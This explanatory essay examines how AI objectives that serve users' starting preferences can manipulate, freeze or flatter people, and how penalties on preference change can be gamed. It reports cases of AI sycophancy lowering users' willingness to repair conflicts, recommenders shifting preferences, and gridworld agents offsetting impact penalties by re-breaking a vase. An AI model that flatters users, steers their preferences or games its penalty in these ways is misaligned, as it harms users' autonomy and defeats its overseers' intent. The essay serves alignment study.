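When several policies tie, the paper lists the one that seems least desirable, which tilts the results somewhat against every objective. It also warns readers not to treat its verdicts as ground truth. The verdict on the water drinker, for example, is open to disagreement. He ends up anxious and still short of his new target, which looks bad, but he does drink the two units he originally wanted.

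The results for Derek, the clickbait readers and the water drinker hold for the starting preferences shown in the table. Carroll and colleagues state them for every possible starting preference, which can't be right, because by their own calculations news is best under the disillusioned reader's reward function. If a reader is already disillusioned when the AI starts work, that function is the starting one, so the AI should serve her news.

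These examples prove that the objective can go wrong, but they don't show how often it will or how many ambitious people are like Derek. Carroll and colleagues, who describe them as "proofs of existence", built them by hand, choosing reward values they thought people might plausibly give if asked.

### People the AI keeps as they were

Suppose Charlie endorsed some unhealthy patterns of thought when the therapy chatbot described earlier learned his preferences. Carroll and colleagues expect the chatbot to encourage those patterns, even if he was bound to question them later. If he does, he ends up changed and frustrated like Derek, with a chatbot that keeps reassuring him about ideas he has given up. But the encouragement may prevent him from questioning them, in which case he keeps his starting preferences and remains pleased with the chatbot.

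A survey would count this second Charlie as a success. In a hypothetical group of 100 people like him, 60 would come to question their thinking within a year if left alone, but only 20 do with the chatbot. At the end of the year, the other 80 think as they did before and approve of the chatbot. If the 20 would have changed their minds anyway, the chatbot has held back 40 people, all of whom approve of it. Comparing each person's views before and after would even make the chatbot seem to influence people less than ordinary life does. Someone could detect the effect on the 40 only by also following a similar group without the chatbot.

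Compared with where he started, then, this Charlie hasn't changed. Compared with the natural evolution of his preferences, he has.

Many people seek therapy because they want someone to challenge them. If Charlie had wanted that at the start, the therapy chatbot would have scored well by challenging him instead of flattering him. But either way, he gets only the kind of help he already knew he wanted. That is a serious limit for a therapist or teacher, who is valuable partly for changing what people think is worth having.

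Diana's case is similar, with less at stake. She is tired and scrolling on the couch. The trainer can leave her alone, which her tired self rates at +10, or nudge her to work out, which that self rates at −100. A nudge would energise her, and her energised self rates nudges at +100 and being left alone at −100. A trainer scored by her tired preferences leaves her on the couch indefinitely, and she never complains because she never becomes the energised self who would object.

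If Diana starts out energised, the trainer nudges her at every step, even when she has become tired again and wants to be left alone. The numbers and transitions are the same as in Bob's case, with exercise in place of conspiracy theories, yet Carroll and colleagues call one policy undesirable and the other hard to assess.

### Changed and content

The easiest case to miss is a later self who has changed and is content with the result. In an example from Carroll and colleagues, Taylor is stuck between becoming a cook and becoming a teacher, and an AI can either do nothing or persuade Taylor to take up one of the two careers. While stuck, Taylor rates the careers equally and prefers either to staying stuck. After taking up either career, Taylor thinks that career was the better choice and that staying stuck would have been worst.

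Under the initial-reward objective, the AI persuades Taylor to take up one of the careers but has no preference between them. Taylor ends up changed and content either way, and few people would object, but the AI has decided what sort of person Taylor becomes for almost no reason. If the cookery course were slightly closer to home and Taylor, while still stuck, valued that at a hundredth of a point, the AI would choose cooking. An AI advising a million people in Taylor's position might send nearly all of them the same way, and nearly all of them would later say that it had advised them well.

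The same thing can happen with changes that the starting self would have hated. Suppose Alice's assistant could keep her to her meal plan with either a sensible weekly menu or coaching that gradually makes her think mostly about food. She eats the same dinners either way, and at the start she doesn't object to either method in itself. With the coaching, she comes to enjoy weighing everything she eats and wouldn't want to go back, though health-first Alice would have been appalled to become that person.

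Her horror doesn't lower the score, because even her starting reward function evaluates only outside events and the AI's actions. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge this limitation of their model and suggest letting reward functions evaluate the change from one reward function to another. Without an extension like this, starting Alice's reward function can penalize what the assistant does or what she eats, but not the change in her preferences.

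So neither Alice will complain, since the later one is content and the earlier one is no longer there to ask. Her satisfaction ratings will be high, and updating the assistant's model of her preferences would only confirm the change, as it would with Bob. If complaints are the only evidence, nobody will ask whether her contentment makes the change acceptable.

To find such cases, researchers would have to record what people want before the AI starts work, then compare them over time with a similar group who don't use it. Randomly assigning people to the two groups helps separate the AI's effects from changes that would have happened anyway.

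### Effects measured in people

Experiments with chatbots have begun to measure side effects of this kind. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) provides the closest parallel to the changed but content user. It compares people who interacted with a sycophantic AI, one that tends to tell users they are right, with people who interacted with a less flattering one. Participants rated, among other things, how right they were in a conflict with someone else and how likely they were to try to repair it. The table gives the estimated effect of sycophancy on each rating, adjusted for factors such as participants' gender and attitudes to AI. The intervals are calculated from the reported standard errors.

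| Outcome | Effect of sycophancy | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Judging oneself to be in the right | +1.08 | 0.84 to 1.32 |
| Likelihood of repairing the conflict | −0.53 | −0.79 to −0.27 |
| Likelihood of using the AI again | +0.51 | 0.26 to 0.76 |
| Rated quality of the response | +0.38 | 0.19 to 0.56 |
| Trust in the AI's performance | +0.29 | 0.13 to 0.46 |
| Moral trust in the AI | +0.31 | 0.11 to 0.50 |

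The sycophantic AI made people less willing to mend a quarrel, yet they rated it more highly. A developer who looked only at quality, trust and repeat use would conclude that it was the better product. All the estimated effects are statistically distinguishable from zero, and the largest is on people's belief that they were right.

People with more favourable attitudes to AI were also more susceptible to sycophancy. Each additional point on the attitude measure was associated with a 0.31 increase in the effect of sycophancy on people's judgment that they were right. This was the only interaction tested that remained significant after correction for multiple tests. The users most likely to seek out a sycophantic system may therefore be the ones it changes most, though a single interaction is fairly weak evidence.

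Users' lower willingness to make peace looks like a by-product of training the AI for high ratings. Carroll and colleagues think RLHF can reward flattery, because raters judge a response after reading it. An AI trained this way gains from the higher rating, but it gains nothing when its user doesn't apologize.

The experiment does not show a lasting change in preferences. Participants who say they are less likely to repair a conflict may still repair it, and their sense of being right may fade by the next morning. They might also have taken the AI's agreement as evidence, which would have changed their beliefs but not their underlying wants. The DR-MDP counts a change in either as a change in θ. Because the experiment compared the flattering AI with another AI, it measures the effect of flattery but not what would have happened if participants had consulted nobody.

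OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) jointly studied longer chatbot use. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) and its companion paper, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), both describe the project's design, and the companion paper reports a longitudinal randomised controlled study. The researchers recruited paid participants online and registered their questions in advance. Their questions included how an engaging voice chatbot compares with a neutral voice chatbot and a text one, and how personal conversations compare with non-personal tasks and open-ended use.

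The outcomes are loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use of it. They are closer to measuring a later self's condition than a rating of the last reply is. People can report loneliness whether or not they like the chatbot, so those reports can reveal a loss that satisfaction scores would hide. Emotional dependence is harder to interpret, because someone who has come to rely on a chatbot for company may be frustrated with that reliance or happy with it, and a dependence score alone doesn't distinguish between the two.

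Both registered questions compare groups of chatbot users, so they can show whether a voice or a type of conversation makes a difference. To measure influence as Carroll and colleagues define it, the researchers would also need a group with no chatbot. Natural evolution matters here because, as *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* notes, loneliness is both a cause and an effect of problematic internet use. The paper also cites earlier findings that chatbots can reduce loneliness, even over short periods, so by-products are not necessarily harmful.

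None of the chatbots in these studies was trained on one person's starting preferences, so the studies don't test the initial-reward objective. They show, or set out to measure, how an AI can affect people in ways that people's approval of it doesn't reveal. Carroll and colleagues don't test the objective on people either. They work out the best policies for constructed examples and leave realistic settings with human data to future work. The training projects by Wan and colleagues and by Sun and colleagues come closer to the objective, but the simulated users in both have fixed preferences, so neither project could measure the satisfaction of a later self whose preferences had changed.

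A direct test would train an assistant only on the preferences people stated at the start. Some months later, the researchers would ask those people what they now wanted and whether the assistant was providing it. They would also ask a randomly chosen group who had not used the assistant what they wanted. The researchers would also need to show the original participants their first answers, since people who are content with how they have changed may not remember wanting anything different.

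## What should count as a loss, and by whose standard

Anyone who wants to correct the initial-reward objective has to decide whether the AI should avoid leaving people frustrated, changing them at all, or changing them by the wrong means. These aims conflict even in the simple cases so far. Taylor's new career is a change that frustrates nobody. Charlie's chatbot keeps him from questioning his unhealthy thinking. He is content and thinks as he did at the start, yet most people would say that something has gone wrong.

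Sometimes frustration is unavoidable. Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, describes Cheragh, who is deciding whether to write a novel. Writing it would raise her literary standards beyond what the novel could meet, so she would wish she hadn't written it. If she doesn't write it, she will keep her present standards, know that the novel would have met them, and wish she had written it. An AI advising Cheragh can't prevent both regrets, so it needs a way to decide which matters more.

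Philosophers usually treat this as a question about prudence, meaning what it makes sense for people to do for their own sake. Bricker (1980), in *Prudence*, holds that we should judge a person's prudence by their own concept of the good. The judgement is then a factual claim about the person rather than an expression of our values. But he recognizes that people's concept of the good changes throughout their lives, which complicates this standard.

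### Letting the earlier self decide

In the *Odyssey*, Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens without steering towards them, so he has his crew tie him to the mast and tells them to ignore any later order to release him. Jon Elster's *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979) made this the standard example of precommitment, which means acting now to make yourself more likely to do a particular thing later. Alice's first request to her assistant has the same form. The economist Thomas Schelling studied people who rely on others to enforce the rules they set for themselves, and Carroll and colleagues compare the AI's role to that of the enforcers.

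The main objection is that the later self may have changed their mind for good reasons. Pettigrew's Fernando can sign an irrevocable agreement to give a tenth of his pension payments to effective charities once he retires. He wants to sign, but he knows that by then he will prefer to give the money to his children. Nothing will be impairing his judgment when he retires, and the pension will be his.

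Derek Parfit's example of a young Russian nobleman raises the same problem. The nobleman, a socialist who will inherit land, signs a document giving it to the peasants and makes his wife promise not to let him revoke it, even if he asks. In middle age, he asks her to let him revoke it. In *Later selves and moral principles*, Parfit (1973) argues that a person's identity over time consists in physical and psychological continuity, which comes in degrees. As the connection to an earlier self weakens, that self's commitments become less binding. On this view, middle-aged Fernando is less bound by a decision he made at 25 than by one he made last week. But the nobleman's wife may reason that if the young man she made the promise to no longer exists, nobody can release her from it.

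A defender of precommitment can reply that it should apply only in cases like that of Ulysses. He foresaw the temptation, it lasted only as long as the song, and afterwards he agreed with his earlier order. Alice's case is similar if her craving passes by morning, but more like Fernando's if she has really changed her mind. The initial-reward objective treats both cases the same. It also binds people who never asked to be bound, such as Charlie, who only gave feedback on what he liked.

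### Wishes that a person no longer has

Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* also considers someone who longed to be a poet when he was young and has since lost the desire. His desire was not conditional on his continuing to have it, so losing it doesn't obviously remove his reason to act on it. Parfit uses such desires against the view that prudence should be neutral between times in a life. Someone who holds that view, and thinks we should provide for what we will want next year, has to explain why what we wanted last year counts for nothing.

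Most people would nonetheless ignore some past wishes. Blandine, an example of Pettigrew's, wanted for years to be a musician, but she has stopped valuing the emotional side of life and now wants to study particle physics. On the same day, friends invite her to join a band and a university offers her a place. It would be odd to tell her to join the band because she used to want to, just as it would be to tell a middle-aged accountant to drive trains because he wanted to when he was six.

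One explanation is that Blandine's old wish no longer counts because she has rejected the values behind it. But the same principle would let her dismiss her future wishes too, if she expects them to depend on values she now rejects. Fernando could then ignore what he will want in retirement without doing anything wrong.

On the first day, the starting preferences, θ₀, are what the person wants now. If their preferences have changed by the end of the year, θ₀ is what they used to want, but the initial-reward objective still gives it all the weight. Few people would give Blandine's old love of music that much authority.

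### Weighing the selves together

Pettigrew came to the problem through his own decision about whether to adopt a child. He knew that becoming a parent might change how much he valued time with a child compared with time with friends. Pettigrew, in *Choosing for Changing Selves I*, describes himself for this purpose as a corporate entity made up of selves with different values. His proposal is to choose by a weighted average of their values. In simplified form, the value of option *a* is

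$$V(a)=\sum_i w_i\,u_i(a),\qquad \sum_i w_i=1$$

where i runs over the person's past, present and future selves if they choose *a*, uᵢ(a) is the value that self i gives the option, and wᵢ is that self's weight.

His example of Aneri shows how much depends on the weights. She can become a police officer or a conservation officer. With her present values, she would find police work frustrating because it leaves little room for self-direction. But people tend to take on the values of their workplace, so she would come to value conformity more if she joined the police. Police work would then suit her new values very slightly better than conservation work suits her present ones.

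Suppose Aneri now rates conservation 6 and the police 3, but would rate the police 6.5 after joining. If her present rating has weight w and her later rating has weight 1 − w, joining the police is worth 3w + 6.5(1 − w). Conservation is worth 6 for any w because it leaves her values as they are. Joining the police is better only if w is below one-seventh.

Krister Bykvist gives a simpler answer in *Prudence for changing selves* (2006). He considers someone who will prefer being unmarried if they marry, and being married if they don't. He argues that a life should be judged by how you feel about it while you are leading it, and that how you would have felt about a life you never led is irrelevant. By this standard, Aneri should compare the 6.5 with the 6 and join the police, and her present dislike of the job doesn't matter.

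Both proposals require numbers from different selves to be on the same scale. Pettigrew discusses several ways to do this, but each needs some assumption beyond the selves' preferences. Someone also has to choose the weights. Carroll and colleagues add that if a person reconsiders the weights at every decision, even reasonable choices can produce inconsistent plans. Aneri might pay for police training and then drop out because she has begun to weigh her selves differently.

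Pettigrew replies that people aren't necessarily irrational just because their changing preferences leave them open to exploitation. This is a fair defence of Aneri, but it is less reassuring when an AI starts projects on her behalf and then abandons them.

Carroll and colleagues point out that Bykvist's view relies on the judgement of future selves, which is doubtful if an AI has manipulated them. A system that could make people love any life could easily meet his standard. But Bykvist asks what is prudent for a person to choose, and a defender can say that this doesn't determine what others may do to them. Even if police work would be better for Aneri, a recruiter wouldn't be entitled to trick her into it.

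### When the later self approves

When people say they are glad they changed, as they often do, taking their word for it can be a mistake even if nobody manipulated them. In Pettigrew's example, Deborah wants a baby but has a virus. If she becomes pregnant now, the child will very probably develop an aggressive cancer at around 40, a risk she can avoid by waiting three months. If she doesn't wait, she will probably love that particular child so much that she wouldn't exchange them for any other. Her later gladness would be sincere and well informed, but it is a poor reason not to wait.

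Elster's 1983 book *Sour Grapes* deals with a related problem. In the fable, a fox that can't reach some grapes decides that they are sour. Elster calls preferences adaptive when they adjust to what a person can get, without the person intending or noticing it. If we judged the fox's situation only by its current preferences, we would conclude that it lost nothing by failing to reach the grapes.

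An AI can produce sour grapes by controlling which options a person has. Suppose Alice's assistant always refuses to order fast food, and after some months she stops wanting any. She may have discovered that she prefers cooking, or she may have stopped wanting fast food because she can't have it, but her satisfaction is the same in both cases.

Donald Bruckner's 2009 paper *In Defense of Adaptive Preferences* argues that many adaptive preferences are rational. A runner who injures her knee and comes to love swimming has adapted to her circumstances, and it would be wrong to discount her enjoyment for that reason. Bruckner uses the person's own appraisal of a preference to decide whether it is worthwhile. The swimmer can know exactly why she took up swimming and still be glad she did, whereas the fox who decides the grapes are sour might change his mind if he realized he thinks so only because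 he can't reach them.

This answer works for the swimmer because her injury changed what she could do but not how she judges it. An AI may change both. After months of coaching that made her think mostly about food, Alice might learn exactly how that happened and approve of every step, because the coaching also changed her idea of a good life.

Similar doubts arise about nudges, which are attempts to steer people's choices without forbidding any option. One familiar test is whether people judge themselves better off after a nudge. As Pettigrew explains in a paper on nudging, L. A. Paul and Cass Sunstein worried that this test fails when a nudge changes a person's values, because the person may approve only as a result of the change. Carroll and colleagues report Pettigrew's alternative, that people should judge the nudge beneficial both before and after it. They should judge it by their overall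 values, which already give some weight to their other selves, and not just by what they want at that moment. Giving every reachable self a veto extends this idea to a whole policy.

### Two people with the same numbers

Carroll and colleagues use the match between Bob's case and Diana's to argue that the numbers alone cannot show which changes are losses.

| What the AI does | Bob with ordinary opinions, or tired Diana | Bob as a believer, or energised Diana |
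|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | +10 | −100 |
| Exposes Bob, or nudges Diana | −100 | +100 |

The transitions match too. Exposing Bob or nudging Diana moves them to the right-hand column, and doing nothing returns them to the left.

Many people would want the AI to leave Bob alone but get Diana off the couch. Any objective that uses only the rewards and transitions must treat the two alike, so it will give the wrong result for one of them. Carroll and colleagues imagine a single system that starts at random in either Bob's situation or Diana's, to show that the designer must choose one objective for both.

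Taking a weighted average of the selves' ratings doesn't avoid the problem. The starting self gets weight w, and the later selves share the remaining 1 − w. If the AI does nothing, Bob keeps his ordinary opinions and every self rates each step at 10. If it exposes him throughout, his starting self rates each step at −100 and his later selves rate it at 100, so the average is 100 − 200w. Doing nothing scores higher when w is above 0.45, so the designer has to set w above 0.45 to protect Bob but below 0.45 to have the AI nudge Diana.

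Rescaling the scores doesn't help either. Under what Pettigrew calls the Zero-One Rule, each self's worst option gets 0 and its best gets 1. Doing nothing then averages 1, and exposure averages 1 − w. So the AI leaves Bob alone however little weight his starting self has, but it also leaves Diana on the couch.

Carroll and colleagues compare adjusting Bob's ratings to strategic voting. Someone might object that if becoming a believer is so bad, ordinary Bob should rate exposure far below −100, enough to outweigh any number of happy years as a believer. But if he may adjust his ratings to get the result he wants, so may the believer, who will raise his own in response, and neither has a reason to stop.

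A better objection is that the model omits relevant facts, such as that conspiracy theories mislead Bob while a nudge tells Diana nothing false. If it included them, the two cases would no longer be identical. Carroll and colleagues accept this but doubt that designers could record everything relevant, or get people to express it in their ratings. A designer can choose by hand which self's preferences should count in two toy examples, but nobody can do so in advance for every change a social media feed might cause in people's hobbies, holidays and politics.

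The argument also depends on the two intuitions. Carroll and colleagues adopt them for the sake of argument and acknowledge that nudging Diana may be paternalistic. Someone who thinks the AI should respect her wish to stay on the couch can consistently treat both cases alike. But that view is hard to hold for every tired person and every nudge, and one pair of cases with opposite answers is enough for the argument.

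The difference between Bob and Diana seems to lie largely in how the AI changes them. Pettigrew (2021), in *Autonomy for Changing Selves*, observes that philosophers have written at length about preference change as a problem for rational choice but have hardly considered what it means for autonomy. So a designer who wants an AI to avoid only illegitimate changes has no agreed account of which changes are illegitimate.

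### Asking the starting self about later selves

A designer could ask the starting self how much the later selves matter, instead of choosing between them. Tired Diana may not want a nudge, but she may care about how she feels this evening. Ordinary Bob may not care whether a Bob who believes in conspiracy theories is happy. These are facts about what Diana and Bob want now, so an AI that serves starting preferences should be able to use them.

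The reward function R_θ(s, a, s′) generally can't account for changes in the person's preferences, so Alice's initial dismay at the prospect of becoming obsessed with food couldn't lower the score. The exception is when the outside states and actions reveal the person's preference state. In Bob's model, exposure always makes him a believer, so his −100 could already include his horror at becoming one.

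The extension that Carroll and colleagues suggest would have the general form R_θ₀(sₜ, θₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁, θₜ₊₁), which still belongs to the starting self but also takes later preference states as inputs. A simple version is

$$\tilde R_{\theta_0}=R_{\theta_0}(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})+c(\theta_t)\,R_{\theta_t}(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})$$

Here c(θₜ) is how much the starting self cares about being content in state θₜ. It is zero for the starting state because the first term already includes the starting preferences.

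Suppose Diana, while tired, sets c at 2 for her energised state. If the trainer nudges her throughout, the first step scores −100 because she is still tired. Each later step scores −100 + 2 × 100 = 100. Doing nothing scores 10 a step. Over three steps, nudging scores 100 in total and doing nothing scores 30, so the trainer nudges her. Bob sets c at 0 for his believing state, so every exposure scores −100 and the system leaves him alone. The extended function separates the two cases because it includes c, which Bob and Diana each set for themselves and which the original function lacked.

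When the score depends on θₜ, Alice's preferences at time t, the AI is no longer indifferent to what she later wants. Two policies that lead to the same dinners can score differently if one leaves her miserable, so her assistant has a reason to ask how she is getting on. Alice's starting preferences could also include not wanting to become obsessed with food, which would rule out the coaching that would make her so.

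However, this protects later selves only as far as the starting self cares about them. If Diana sets c at 1, each later nudge scores −100 + 100 = 0, which is less than 10, so she stays on the couch. People may also care very little about their selves decades away. In Pettigrew's example, Erik can pay an extra £50 into his pension this month for a trip to a high-octane theme park when he is 90. He would love the trip now but probably won't at 90. If he sets c near zero for his 90-year-old self, an assistant that serves his present tastes may well book it.

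The starting self may also want never to change. Mollabagher and Naghizadeh (2025), in *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users*, model users who enjoy recommended content but want to keep their original opinions. An opinion x lies between −1 and 1, and a user's utility over K steps is

$$U=\lambda\,\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=0}^{K-1}\text{clk}_i\,R^A(|x_i-u_i|)\;-\;(1-\lambda)\,|x_K-x_0|$$

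The first term is the average enjoyment from clicking on content uᵢ, which is higher when the content is close to the user's current opinion. The variable clkᵢ is 1 if the user clicks and 0 otherwise. The second term penalises the distance between the user's final and initial opinions, and λ sets the balance between the two terms.

In Mollabagher and Naghizadeh's model, a user who starts at −1 and always clicks on content at +1 will drift towards it. If the original opinion has a weight of 0.4 and the latest one 0.2, which the model permits, the user's opinion settles at 0. If the user gradually stops clicking, it returns to −1. Mollabagher and Naghizadeh show that users can protect themselves in this way, which is useful if the platform is misleading them. But the user's utility function penalises the drift equally if the articles were true and the user learned something. An AI that maximised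 this utility on the user's behalf would have a reason to keep good arguments away from them.

Other people want their preferences to change. In Pettigrew's example, Giang values seriousness in everything but would like to value it slightly less and make more room for frivolity. He expects this to happen if he spends more time with his friend Gail. An extended reward function could count this change as a gain, whereas a penalty on all preference change would count against seeing Gail. The economist David George proposes using such preferences about preferences to judge a person's welfare. This works as long as they don't change along with the preferences they are about, as Carroll and colleagues explain, but a long relationship with an AI could change both.

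Even people who care about their later selves may misjudge what those selves will want. Economists call one common error projection bias, which is the tendency to expect our future tastes to resemble our present ones more than they will. Hungry shoppers, for example, buy too much food for the week. A simple model of the error is

$$\text{forecast}=(1-p)\times\text{later rating}+p\times\text{present rating}$$

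where p runs from 0 for an accurate forecast to 1 for someone who expects no change at all.

Tired Diana rates a nudge at −100, and her energised self will rate it at +100. If p is 0.5, she expects to rate it at 0. If the designer asks her to forecast her later ratings, each later nudge scores −100 + 2 × 0 = −100, and the trainer leaves her on the couch although she cares about her later self as much as before. The designer could use her actual later ratings instead, but Diana would still have to decide while tired how much those ratings should count.

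## Penalties on how far a person's preferences move

Instead of asking tired Diana how much her energised self should matter, a designer could charge the AI for every change in her preferences, whatever she thinks of the change. The AI keeps its starting-preference score but pays a penalty that grows with the distance between the person's preferences and some reference course:

$$U_{\text{pen}}=\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}R_{\theta_0}(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})\;-\;\lambda\sum_{t=1}^{H}d(\theta_t,\theta_t^{\text{ref}})$$

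Here θₜ^ref is the preference state at step t of the reference course, d measures the distance between two preference states, and λ is the number of points deducted per unit of distance at each step.

Even a tiny λ ends the exact indifference described earlier, because it breaks ties. Alice's assistant now scores higher for the weekly menu than for the coaching that makes her think mostly about food, because the menu moves her preferences less. For the same reason, the AI would put a second glass of water on the man's desk instead of making him anxious. The penalty therefore removes by-product changes that the AI can avoid without lowering its score. The AI still makes any change that raises its score by more than the penalty.

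### Distance from the starting preferences

The simplest reference is the person's starting state. In an invented example, a person's preferences start at 0 on a line and, without any AI, drift by 0.5 a step for ten steps. The distance from the start is 0.5 after one step, 1 after two and 5 after ten, and the ten distances add up to 27.5.

At λ = 1, an AI that does nothing therefore loses 27.5 points. It would sacrifice up to 27.5 points of its starting-preference score to keep the person's preferences from changing. Under the plain initial-reward objective, the AI might cause lock-in while pursuing another goal, but this penalty rewards lock-in directly.

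The user's utility function in Mollabagher and Naghizadeh's 2025 model includes a similar penalty, but it counts only how far the user's preferences are from where they started at the end. The penalty for the natural drift is then 5 instead of 27.5, which weakens the incentive to freeze the person's preferences. However, the AI could move them any distance along the way without penalty, provided it moved them back before the last step.

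### Distance from natural evolution

The other obvious reference is how the person's preferences would evolve under the inaction policy. The table gives the summed distances for three courses in the invented example.

| What the AI does | Person's position after ten steps | Summed distance from the start | Summed distance from natural evolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5 | 27.5 | 0 |
| Holds the person at the start | 0 | 0 | 27.5 |
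| Speeds the drift to 0.8 a step | 8 | 44 | 16.5 |

Inaction now carries no penalty, and freezing the person's preferences carries the same penalty that letting them drift did before. Suppose the action that speeds up the drift is worth 20 points by the starting preferences. It adds 16.5 units of distance, so the AI takes it only if the added penalty, 16.5λ, is less than 20, or λ is below about 1.21.

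That threshold is the same whether the person is delighted or miserable at position 8. Derek, the reluctant poet, stays ambitious and doesn't write if left alone. If his unhappy state counts as one unit away from his ambitious one, each step he spends in it as a poet adds g points to the AI's score and subtracts λ, so the AI keeps him writing when g is greater than λ. His own rating of those steps still has no effect on the score. When λ is greater than g, the penalty protects him, but it would also stop the AI from helping him become a poet if he would have come to love the work.

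No choice of λ fixes this in general. Suppose another action worth 10 points, such as teaching the person to cook, would change their preferences just as much and leave them grateful. The AI takes it only if λ is below about 0.61, so any λ high enough to block a harmful action worth 20 points also blocks the cooking lessons. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) make the same objection to penalties on any of an AI's side effects. Side effects can be good, neutral or bad, and a measure that ignores their value leads the AI to worse solutions.

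The penalty also stops helping people once they have changed permanently. Suppose clickbait has made readers permanently distrust a recommender system. Their preferences will stay equally far from where they would have evolved naturally, whatever they are shown next. The penalty therefore no longer affects the system's choices, and the system keeps serving clickbait.

### Steering people back to lower the penalty

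Suppose an action worth 10 points speeds the person's drift to 0.8 a step for the first five steps, before it returns to the natural rate. The gap between the person's preferences and where they would have drifted naturally grows to 1.5 and stays there. Added up over every step, the gap comes to 12. At λ = 1, the AI would lose 2 points overall, so it leaves the person alone. Because the penalty keeps adding up while the gap remains, an AI that can reverse a change may have a reason to do so even when the person would rather keep it.

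Now suppose the AI can push the person back to their natural course at step six, but loses 1 point for doing so. The distance falls from 12 to 4.5, and the plan is worth 10 − 4.5 − 1 = 4.5 points. The AI therefore changes the person's preferences and then changes them back, ignoring whether the person had come to like the new ones. If the second push weren't possible, the penalty would have prevented the first.

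Researchers call this offsetting, and they have seen it before in work on side effects, the damage an AI does to its surroundings while pursuing a task. *Low impact*, an entry on the AI alignment website Arbital, lists offsetting as a foreseeable difficulty with penalising an AI for how far its outcome differs from the outcome of doing nothing. In the entry's example, an AI has to cure cancer with as little impact as possible. Each patient who survives makes the world differ from the one in which the AI did nothing, so the AI could lower its penalty by making sure that the patient dies of something else.

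Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, tested offsetting in gridworlds, which are small simulated worlds made of squares. They reduce the AI's reward at each step by β times a distance, so β has the same role as λ. In one gridworld, a vase on a conveyor belt will break if it reaches the end, and the AI earns 50 points for taking it off. The vase would have broken if the AI had done nothing, so an intact vase counts as a deviation. Under several versions of the penalty, the AI took the vase off the belt, collected its reward, and then put the vase back on the belt to break.

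A second gridworld shows a problem with using the starting state as the reference. A dish of sushi moves along a belt towards a hungry person, who will eat it if it arrives. The AI can reach its goal just as quickly whether or not it touches the dish. But eating is irreversible, so under two of the three distance measures the AI took the sushi away to keep the world closer to how it began. The same incentive leads an AI to stop a person's preferences from drifting.

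In both cases, the penalty caused the bad behaviour. On a scale where 1 is the best possible performance and 0 is the unwanted behaviour, an AI with no penalty scored 0.98 in the vase world and 0.8 in the sushi world. The AIs that put the vase back or took the sushi away scored 0. Krakovna and colleagues tried eight values of β between 0.1 and 300 for each penalty and reported the best, so a badly chosen weight doesn't explain these failures.

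Their remedy is the stepwise inaction baseline, which they adapt from earlier work by Alexander Turner and colleagues. At each step, it compares what happens after the AI's action with what would have happened if the AI had done nothing at that step only. Both outcomes include the effects of the AI's earlier actions. With this baseline, none of the penalties made the AI put the vase back or take the sushi.

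The stepwise baseline penalizes the AI for each push on a person's preferences when it happens. But comparing only the next step would miss delayed effects. If Alice's assistant gives her a book that changes her outlook three weeks later, she will already have the book in both futures by the time it affects her. Krakovna and colleagues therefore predict how both futures would unfold if the AI did nothing more, and add up the differences.

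In the invented example, each of the first five steps moves the person an extra 0.3, and each shift lasts until step ten. The stepwise penalty adds up to 12, the same as before. But the AI now incurs all of it by step five, and reversing the change doesn't reduce it. Pushing the person back by 1.5 would itself be a departure from inaction, lasting five steps and adding another 7.5. So at λ = 1 the AI leaves the person alone from the beginning.

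The drawback of the stepwise penalty is that it penalises an AI for reversing what it has done, which it sometimes should do. If Alice's assistant has frightened her about heart disease to keep her to her diet, most people would want it to calm her down afterwards, but the penalty applies to that change too. *Flo's summary for the Alignment Newsletter* describes this as a trade-off between penalising delayed effects and avoiding incentives to offset. Under the stepwise baseline, the AI also has no reason to stop an unwanted effect it has already started.

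Lindner and colleagues consider offsetting desirable when it undoes something that was only a means to completing the task, and undesirable when it undoes a consequence of completing it. Alice's fear was a means, so the assistant should relieve it. If she had asked for help learning to enjoy vegetables, the new taste would be the result she wanted, and reversing it would defeat her request. The distance d is the same in either case, so the designer would need a separate record of which changes the person asked for.

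The stepwise baseline also depends on what happens when the AI stops. Krakovna and colleagues describe an AI driving a car along a winding road. If it does nothing, the car crashes. The penalty is measured against that crash, so the AI gets no penalty for spilling coffee on the seats. The same problem could arise when a person relies on a chatbot. Suppose Charlie talks to his therapy chatbot every night, and one night of silence would convince him that nobody cares about him. The chatbot would then get no penalty for a reply that convinced him of the same thing.

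### Measuring the distance

So far, preferences have been points on a line. A real penalty would need a way to compare a change in Alice's taste in music with a change in her politics, and its effect would depend on what it measured. One of the measures that Krakovna and colleagues test depends only on whether the AI can still get back to the reference state. Once the AI has done something irreversible, the penalty is at its maximum, whether the AI has broken one vase or a hundred. People can rarely return exactly to what they were, so a preference penalty of this kind would soon reach its maximum, and the AI could then change them further with no added penalty.

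Their alternative, relative reachability, counts how many states have become harder to reach than they would have been under the reference course. A designer could apply this to preferences by penalizing the AI for making certain views or tastes harder for a person to acquire. The penalty would be small for helping Alice to enjoy cooking if she could easily lose interest again, and large for coaching that left her unable to think about anything but food.

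One version of this measure penalises only losses and ignores how long a return would take. Under that version, the AI never put the vase back on the belt, because taking it off was reversible and so there was no penalty to offset. But for the same reason, a reversible change in preferences would carry no penalty, however unpleasant it was. Derek could hate his life as a poet, and the AI would not be penalised as long as he could still regain his ambition.

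### A recommender that paid for moving its users

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) tried penalties on preference change in an early experiment with simulated users. A recommender shows each user a selection of items, and the user picks one. Preferences and items are directions on a circle, and a user values an item most when it points the same way as their preference. Carroll and colleagues call an item's value to the user "engagement".

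The users started with preferences around 130 degrees. At each step, they tended to move towards preferences that their current feed would satisfy, a rule adapted from an economic theory of how people choose their own preferences. Users near 80 degrees, and especially those near 270, chose less randomly than others, so a recommender could get more engagement out of them. Carroll and colleagues built in this difference to give a far-sighted recommender a reason to shift users' preferences.

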